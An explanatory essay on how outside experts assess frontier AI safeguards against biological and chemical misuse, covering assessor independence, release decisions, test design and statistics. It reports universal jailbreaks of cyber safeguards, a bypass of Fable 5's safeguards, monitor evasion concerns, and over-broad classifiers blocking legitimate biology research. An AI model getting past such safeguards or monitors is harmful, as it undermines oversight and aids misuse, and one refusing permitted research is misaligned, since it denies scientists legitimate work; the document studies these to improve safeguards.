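Critics of self-assessment think developers have too much control over the evidence. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Using an outside evaluator only partly solves this problem if the company pays them.

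SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments unpaid. Its principles require it to disclose whether it was paid and forbid payment that depends on the results. These rules remove the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but an assessor that wants another contract still has a reason to avoid conflict. Even an unpaid assessor needs the developer's goodwill, because only the developer can provide an unreleased model.

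Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Assessors would then depend less on any one company's money, but they would still need each company to give them access. Because the Forum represents the developers, the assessors' independence would also depend heavily on who chose them.

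Confidentiality agreements can give a developer power over what the public learns. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it reports that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight, although it considers such reviews reasonable and supports the arrangement as an experiment.

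SecureBio's stated terms are stricter. A developer may see a report in advance and point out confidential business information, but it may not remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

An invented example shows why the right to block a report matters even if every published report is honest. Suppose that a sound safeguard gets a favourable report 80% of the time and a flawed one 40% of the time, and that a reader initially thinks the two are equally likely. If the developer announces a single assessment in advance and the report is favourable, the reader should now be 67% confident that the safeguard is sound:

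0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.67

Now suppose the developer privately commissions three independent assessments and publishes only a favourable one. The chance of at least one favourable report is 99% for a sound safeguard and 78% for a flawed one, so the reader's confidence that the safeguard is sound should rise only to 56%. The published report is much weaker evidence, even though no assessor has written anything false. Announcing every assessment before it starts would prevent this.

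### Short access and the developer's own summary

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for a week. Three PhD biologists spent about 22 hours in total talking to it. They could learn a lot about the model's knowledge in that time, but they could not imitate the persistent attacker in OpenAI's threat model. SecureBio reports that it did not systematically test whether the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

Assessors can also run out of time after finding a problem. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but the Institute could not verify that the final version worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that this left the public relying on OpenAI's word. OpenAI did have some evidence, since it reported that its own external testing campaigns had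 confirmed the fix, but the Institute's testers were best placed to check it because they had found the jailbreak.

Outside commentary on ChatGPT agent shows how much readers depend on the developer's summary of expert work. Nikki Teran, a consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised the release in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. She listed the "extensive external red teaming" among the practices other developers should copy, but asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks. AI Lab Watch was more sceptical in *ChatGPT Agent*, noting that OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities testers found, which left it unclear how hard the next ones would be to find.

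Both comments are reasonable. The testing improved the product, as Teran's praise implies, but a list of repaired faults is weak evidence of how many remain. Neither commentator had tested the system, so both relied on what OpenAI published.

Developers' reports often omit details that a specialist would need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares such reports with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. Some of the missing details may be hazardous to publish, but developers can safely disclose how long an assessor had access and who funded the assessor.

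### Developers' replies on security and speed

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A model without refusals is dangerous if it leaks, and a tester who can read a monitor's reasoning learns how to evade the monitor. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants assessors to prove they can protect sensitive material before they receive any, and then to receive only what they need. The NNSA's work with Anthropic showed that secrecy also limits what nuclear weapons experts can share.

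These concerns justify careful vetting and secure facilities. They don't justify giving a vetted assessor too little time, or control over an assessor's conclusions.

Speed is harder to reconcile with independence, because rerunning a full set of tests takes time and computing power that a developer could use to prepare the release. OpenAI addresses this by working repeatedly with the same organisations, which already know its taxonomies. For GPT-5.6, four private red-teaming organisations had more than a month to test, beginning on 3 June. OpenAI let them see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts in real time, which no ordinary attacker could do.

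Returning testers probably find more faults per week than newcomers would. But testers who have learned OpenAI's taxonomy may be less likely to question it, and organisations that return for every launch have more to lose by objecting. A developer could use returning testers for speed and still give a newcomer with a different threat model some time with the system.

A staged release can also ease the pressure by letting assessors examine the real product before everyone has it. SecureBio, for example, tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release. The delay protects the public only if the developer is prepared to hold back the general release when the results are bad.

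### Who decides when experts object

OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient for release, and outside experts have no veto at any stage. For GPT-5.6, staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, which informed a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI employees. The company then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for general release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership may reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

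Anthropic's arrangement in 2025 was similar. Its Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board's members. The policy provided for feedback from outside experts but did not require the company to follow it.

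The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, then released the model even though the Institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI had reasons to release the model anyway. It accepts that any model will have some jailbreaks and relies on other layers of protection to make them harder to use. The Institute also had inside information again, so an ordinary attacker would probably need longer to find the same faults. And expecting to find more faults does not amount to recommending against release. But OpenAI alone judged whether these reasons were good enough.

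If the experts had a veto, they might use it too often, especially if they would be blamed for a disaster but never for a delayed vaccine. Virologists also have no special authority on how to weigh the risk of an attack against the benefits of legitimate research. It would be more reasonable to leave the decision to the developer, but to require it to answer a serious objection in writing and let the expert publish the objection, as far as security allows, so that the developer can't quietly ignore it.

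### What the rules ask of assessors

An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported them accurately without knowing any virology, but checking whether those were the right tests requires someone who knows the field.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience evaluating models. Exceptions include models that are no riskier than one already assessed and developers that search early but find nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal because qualified evaluators are scarce. Signing is voluntary, but the code is meant to help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

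Illinois legislators have considered making outside checks compulsory. Transformer reported in April 2026 that AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, had endorsed two bills, HB 4705 and SB 3261, that would require verification that companies comply with their own safety policies. This is mainly a task for auditors, who could find that a company fully complies with its policy even if the policy has a dangerous gap.

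Some assessors have also written rules for themselves. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The parts that SecureBio describes cover access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, and disclosure. They would help a reader judge whether an assessor was free to report its findings, but not whether it had enough expertise in biology to do the assessment well.

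The most recent commitments come from the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

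Embedding experts in the company could solve some of the problems with short access. METR argued in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that establishing whether models are merely getting better at evading a company's monitoring requires deep access to its internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing doesn't provide. An embedded biologist could read the cases that a classifier passed, see which expert comments the company rejected, and return after each update. An embedded auditor with no training in biology could miss a dangerous answer in the same records.

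## A workable process, from choosing experts to repeating the checks

An embedded expert still needs a procedure for deciding which claim to check, which cases to use and what to do after a bad result. No developer appears to have published a complete one. The nine stages in the table are a synthesis, and most come from what developers, government institutes and outside assessors have published about parts of the work. The conditions for moving to the next stage are largely inferred from the problems those organisations ran into.

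| Stage | Who acts | What they produce | What must be true before the next stage | What developers have published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the claim | Safety staff and a specialist in misuse | A short claim with numbers in it | A test could prove the claim false | Mostly broad claims |
| Choose and vet experts | Security staff and an outside scientific body | A panel with declared interests | The panel knows laboratory work, misuse and ordinary use | Numbers and qualifications, not how they chose |
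| Agree the taxonomy | The panel and policy staff | Graded rules with examples | Experts who didn't write the rules apply them alike | Summaries |
| Label and adjudicate | Two raters per case, a third for disputes | A labelled test set and a record of disputes | The disputes are too few to decide the result | Very little |
| Build the measure | Engineers | A trained model or classifier | The engineers haven't seen the test cases | A good deal |
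| Test on unseen cases | Staff who didn't build the measure | Error rates for each product and type of risk | Someone has compared the results with the claim | Headline rates |
| Decide on release | Company leadership | A written decision that answers the experts' objections | A named person is responsible for problems after release | Who decides |
| Monitor | Operations staff, with experts reading a sample | Missed cases and false alarms | Somebody has the authority to act on them | The tools, not how often experts read conversations that passed |
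| Repeat | Whoever is responsible for the claim | New results, or a narrower claim | | Single updates, no timetable for experts |

Developers haven't published enough detail for another company to copy how they vet experts, resolve disagreements between them, or repeat the checks. For example, OpenAI reports that biology experts labelled every test case for ChatGPT agent's monitor by hand and "cross calibrated" the labels, but not how many cases there were, how often the experts agreed, or how they resolved disagreements.

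### Fixing the claim, the panel and the rules

Suppose a developer wants a classifier to block help with making highly toxic chemicals without getting in the way of students and industrial chemists. A panel of chemists can label cases to check the claim that, for public users, the classifier blocks at least 90% of requests for practical help with these chemicals and no more than 1% of ordinary chemistry questions. The panel can't use labels to check a claim that the safeguards prevent severe harm, much like the one OpenAI made for ChatGPT agent, because that depends on how persistent attackers are and what they can do in a laboratory.

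The claim should also be limited to the product, because someone blocked by the chemistry classifier can try a more permissive model, although its answers may be worse. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 BioTIER requests that a model should refuse.

The panel needs a chemist who has handled toxic compounds, someone who has worked on chemical weapons control, and someone who knows what chemists ask for legitimate reasons, such as a teacher or an industrial researcher. A doctorate in chemistry is too loose a requirement. The right standard is closer to the experience of the two virologists who questioned ChatGPT agent for SecureBio, who had six and ten years of hands-on work with highly pathogenic human viruses.

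Vetting should cover each candidate's identity, employment and any payments from the developer or its competitors. A short trial would also help, in which each candidate labels 20 cases that other experts already agree on and writes a sentence explaining each label. The explanations matter because someone who reaches the right label for a bad reason will probably mislabel an unfamiliar case.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) is the best public example of the stages from taxonomy to test. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in detail which harmless uses to allow, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then made new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and verified that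 it still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's testing, the retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the less capable model.

Removing the classifier altogether would have produced a fall of 100%, so readers also need to know what share of harmful requests the classifier caught before and after the change. Anthropic doesn't report that share, how many experts commented, or whether any of them looked at the retrained classifier.

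Before anyone labels hundreds of chemistry cases, two experts who didn't write the labeling rules should apply the rules to about 30 of them. Policy staff can quickly rewrite any unclear sentence that makes the experts disagree, but if they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, the company has to decide and record its decision.

### What 77 expert hours buy

The developer's test set has 400 cases, 200 harmful and 200 harmless. Two chemists each label every case, spending five minutes per case. They disagree on 60, and a third chemist spends ten minutes settling each of those.

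(400 × 2 × 5 + 60 × 10) / 60 ≈ 77 hours

For comparison, the seven specialists who tried ChatGPT agent without refusals spent 21 to 35 hours on it in total, and SecureBio's two virologists spent about ten. However, both groups were exploring the model rather than labelling cases.

The classifier catches 190 of the 200 harmful cases, a recall of 95%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.03

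or three percentage points. True recall on cases like these is therefore probably between 92% and 98%, which is good enough for the claim of 90%.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of harmful cases, so halving it takes four times as many. The table assumes that the chemists continue to disagree about 15% of cases.

| Test set | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Margin on recall | Expert hours |
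|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 200 | 3 points | 77 |
| More harmful cases only | 800 | 200 | 1.5 points | 192 |
| More of both | 800 | 800 | 1.5 points | 307 |

If a developer makes the whole test four times as large, 115 of the hours don't improve its estimate of recall. Even the shorter option takes 115 hours more than the original, for a margin that the 90% claim didn't need.

Adding more cases also doesn't fix doubtful labels. Suppose the classifier let through ten disputed cases that the third chemist ruled harmless but a different chemist would have ruled harmful. Under that chemist's labels, recall would be 190 out of 210, or 90.5%, a drop larger than the margin of error. A test four times the size would have about four times as many disputes, so the problem would remain. The developer should report recall with and without the disputed cases.

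The test's 200 harmless cases are too few to check the 1% false positive rate the developer promised. Even if the classifier flagged none of them, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. Three thousand harmless questions would be enough, but having two chemists label them all would take 500 hours. General staff can instead collect the questions from textbooks and coursework, and the chemists need only read the ones the classifier flags. If it flags 15, that takes the chemists two and a half hours in total. They should also read about 100 of the unflagged questions, chosen at random, in case the staff included a dangerous one by mistake.

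These hours don't include writing the cases. If a realistic case takes half an hour to write, 400 would take 200 hours, more than twice as long as labelling them. For BioTIER, specialists wrote all 542 prompts by hand. Having a model draft the cases is cheaper, as ExpGuard showed, but someone on the panel then has to look for hazards the model missed.

### Testing each product separately

Engineers who know the test cases will tune the classifier to them, even without meaning to, so a different team should control access to the test set. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some of the prompts and hiding the rest, which lets outsiders judge the quality of the set while keeping the hidden prompts useful for testing.

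The test should cover the whole product as people use it. For models that operate laboratory software or order materials, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends testing the agent together with all its tools. Evaluators would check whether the agent splits a dangerous job into harmless-looking parts, and whether anyone can interrupt it when something goes wrong.

One model may also be released as several products. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards, the first for everyone and the second for approved users. In that case, a recall figure for "the model" would be meaningless without the name of the product tested.

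In June 2026, the research organisation GovAI published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers. Developers would use shared benchmarks and give results for each category of biological risk, along with false positive rates on harmless prompts. They would also report how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model then performs.

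These requirements are sensible, but meeting them takes a lot of expert time. If the 200 harmful chemistry cases fall into five equal categories, each has only 40, and the margin on recall in each category grows to about seven points. Getting it back to three would take 1,000 harmful cases and, with the same 200 harmless ones, about 230 expert hours. Companies could share this work by using one panel's labels in a shared benchmark, but any hazard the panel overlooked would then be missing from every company's test.

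GovAI also sketches how to combine results from all the layers into a "safeguard level" for each deployment, to show whether its safeguards are adequate against a particular kind of attacker. GovAI presents this method as preliminary, partly because current tests concentrate on the model and reveal little about access controls or monitoring. A single level would be easy to compare between companies, but experts would still need the separate results to identify a weak layer.

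When the results arrive, leadership should compare them with the limits in the original claim, because a company that picks its limits after seeing the results can choose ones the results already meet.

### What trusted access changes

A classifier strict enough for the public will block many professional chemists, so developers have started to give vetted users a less restricted product. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lets its models give approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. The models still block help with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model that only approved organisations can use.

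The correct response to many of the panel's cases is reversed for vetted users. Suppose that 120 of the 200 harmful chemistry cases are dual-use and 80 are about weapons. The public classifier should block all 200, but the version for vetted chemists should block only the 80 weapons cases. If the raters recorded each case's level in the taxonomy, instead of just "harmful", nobody has to label it again. But recall for vetted users is now measured on 80 cases, so its margin of error rises from three percentage points to about five. Adding another 120 weapons cases would bring it back down and take about 23 expert hours.

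The remaining boundary is also harder to judge. A detailed question about a toxic compound stands out among the public, but professional toxicologists all ask such questions, so someone among them with bad intentions is harder to spot.

Experts therefore have to help validate the admission process too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls access control the most consequential layer because it determines whether a developer can enforce the other layers. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. It also covers channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The institution has to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

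Administrative staff can check nearly all of that. But only someone who knows the field can judge whether a project needs the detail its applicants want, and the published terms don't specify who at OpenAI makes that judgement. A developer could test its own process by having experts write a few fictitious applications, some with a plausible purpose that doesn't require the access requested, and seeing which ones its staff approve.

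Credentials alone are a weak way to screen experts. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026. One involved a user affiliated with a military research institute who, after Claude refused a request, tried to reach less restricted models by hiding their location. An identity check might only have confirmed that these people were scientists. Anthropic stressed that intent is hard to judge in biological research.

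GovAI recommends that developers who relax a model's restrictions for vetted researchers add oversight to compensate. OpenAI's terms provide some through the named overseer and the duty to report, but rely heavily on the institution to notice misuse by its own staff. A useful second check would be for an expert at the developer to occasionally compare an approved project with what its members ask the model, provided that the researchers know and agree.

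### Flaws found after release

OpenAI's procedure for ChatGPT agent is the most detailed public account of how to handle flaws found after release. Reports come from social media, from the company's monitoring of biology questions, and from a bounty programme in which selected researchers try to make the model answer a series of questions with a single jailbreak. A remediation team then reproduces the attack and confirms that the safeguards missed it. The team may patch the automated systems, update the policy and the safety tests, and decide whether the model needs retraining. It also reviews all the flaws and repairs at regular meetings.

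The most valuable part of the published procedure is adding each flaw to the safety tests, because a later update then can't reopen the gap unnoticed. But the procedure lacks a specialist at the start to judge how much the leaked answer would have helped an attacker and which related questions might expose answers in the same way. A security engineer can't make either judgment about a chemical synthesis. The team also needs a way to handle reports of answers that are harmful even though the policy allows them.

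A fix needs to be tested against more than the attack that prompted it. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It later trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That is a good result, but it gives little indication of how the classifier would handle variations on the technique.

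The episode also shows the problem with having no agreed procedure. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes government officials improvising and informally passing on their concerns about the safeguards.

### When to repeat the checks

GovAI recommends that developers report how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge and specify how requirements tighten as a model becomes more helpful to attackers, even within one capability tier. For the chemistry classifier, five events should trigger a new check.

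| Trigger | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | An answer that was too vague or wrong to help may now be useful | Capability tests, then the full safeguard test |
| Changed filter | Recall and false positives can both move | The full test, with some new cases |
| New access tier | The right response to the same request changes | The taxonomy for that tier, then its own test |
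| New scientific method or tool | Experts drew the line with older methods in mind | The threat model first, then new cases |
| Incident | Somebody found a case the test didn't cover | The failed case, variations on it, and the other tiers |

The developer controls the first three and can add a check for them to the release schedule. New science is easier to miss, because the classifier will keep getting the same good score on the old cases. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate restricted biological tools from public literature and open-source software, or help users restore abilities that a tool's developers had removed. If the same happened in chemistry, a rule based on who has access to a tool would stop working even if the classifier stayed the same. One member of the panel should be paid to follow the field and tell the developer when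 a rule is out of date.

Repeating a test takes much less work than creating it. Once the chemists have labelled the 400 cases, software can run them every week, and the experts need to read only the cases whose verdict has changed. Weekly runs are frequent enough to catch shifts that happen within weeks, like those BioTIER recorded. To keep the test current, the panel could replace 100 cases at each major release, which takes about 19 hours of labelling.

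Repeating the checks on a fixed schedule is a useful backstop when nothing else prompts them. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested that developers publish a system card with every release or major new capability, and a risk report at least every six months. Six months is a reasonable interval for asking experts to reconsider the threat model, but filters need testing far more often.

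### Too few experts and too little time

Each of the two chemists needs about 33 hours to label 400 cases. At four hours a day, which is plenty for such demanding work, they would finish in just over eight working days, longer than the one week SecureBio had with GPT-5.5. Four pairs could divide the cases and finish in a little over two days, but the developer would need eight vetted raters, all applying the rules the same way.

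It helps to do most of the work before the model exists. The panel can agree on the taxonomy and label requests months ahead, and only has to wait for the new model to review its answers. A developer that keeps a standing panel on retainer also avoids vetting people in the week before a launch, though it should bring in some newcomers each year.

When the schedule still leaves too little time, the developer can start with a filter that is much too broad and narrow it as the experts finish each area. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, estimating that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. A broad filter requires less expertise, since most people can tell whether a question is about biology, and its mistakes mostly inconvenience users instead of helping attackers. It still needs testing against disguised requests and jailbreaks.

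A broad filter also blocks legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug development, while an access programme Anthropic was setting up with the US government had enrolled its first participants. Life scientists can now apply to a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A developer that launches with a broad filter should publish a date for reviewing it, because the researchers it blocks have no other way to speed up that review.

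### Protecting the raters

A mental health clinician who labels 400 conversations about suicide at five minutes each will spend more than 30 hours reading them. Ordinary precautions would include describing the material before people sign up, limiting the hours per day, mixing in harmless cases, letting raters skip a case without giving a reason, and paying for counselling. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT agent doesn't mention any precautions for the biologists who labelled its cases.

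For chemists, the material is more likely to be dangerous to possess than distressing. Someone who has labelled 200 harmful requests and the model's best answers has read a collection that no attacker could easily assemble. The developer can keep the cases on locked-down computers, log who opens them, and divide the worst ones among raters so that nobody sees the full set. Raters also need to know whom to call if someone asks them for the material.

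Redacting a single detail, such as a temperature, to protect the rater may hide what makes the answer dangerous. Raters can often judge a request without seeing any answer, so the developer should show full answers only when the label depends on the answer.

### Work that doesn't need a specialist

Scarce experts shouldn't spend time on questions that other people or software can answer. OpenAI used automatically generated labels to test the classifier that decides whether a conversation is about biology, and kept its biology experts for the monitor that judges how dangerous the content is. This division is sensible because recognising that a conversation is about biology takes much less knowledge than recognising that it is dangerous. OpenAI also set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology conversations.

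Software can also detect whether a model refused, as BioTIER's three small grading models did with high agreement. Marshall and colleagues also used language models to look for gaps in their prompts. The models rated each prompt for qualities such as detail and implied skill, and the experts wrote more prompts where coverage was thin. This works for gaps in categories the experts have already named, but a model that rates existing prompts can't be relied on to identify a missing category.

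General staff can write and label requests with an openly harmful aim, confirm an applicant's identity, and check that the company ran the tests it promised. They can also handle much of the enforcement. In OpenAI's trial, operations staff reviewed and banned the testers' accounts, although OpenAI reports that experts in biological threats help review real accounts.

For the chemistry classifier, that leaves the panel with the taxonomy, the borderline cases, the disputes, and a regular sample of real conversations. Fifty conversations a month, each read by two chemists, would take about eight hours. Most should be conversations that the classifier only just let through or classified differently from a second model, and a few should be chosen at random.
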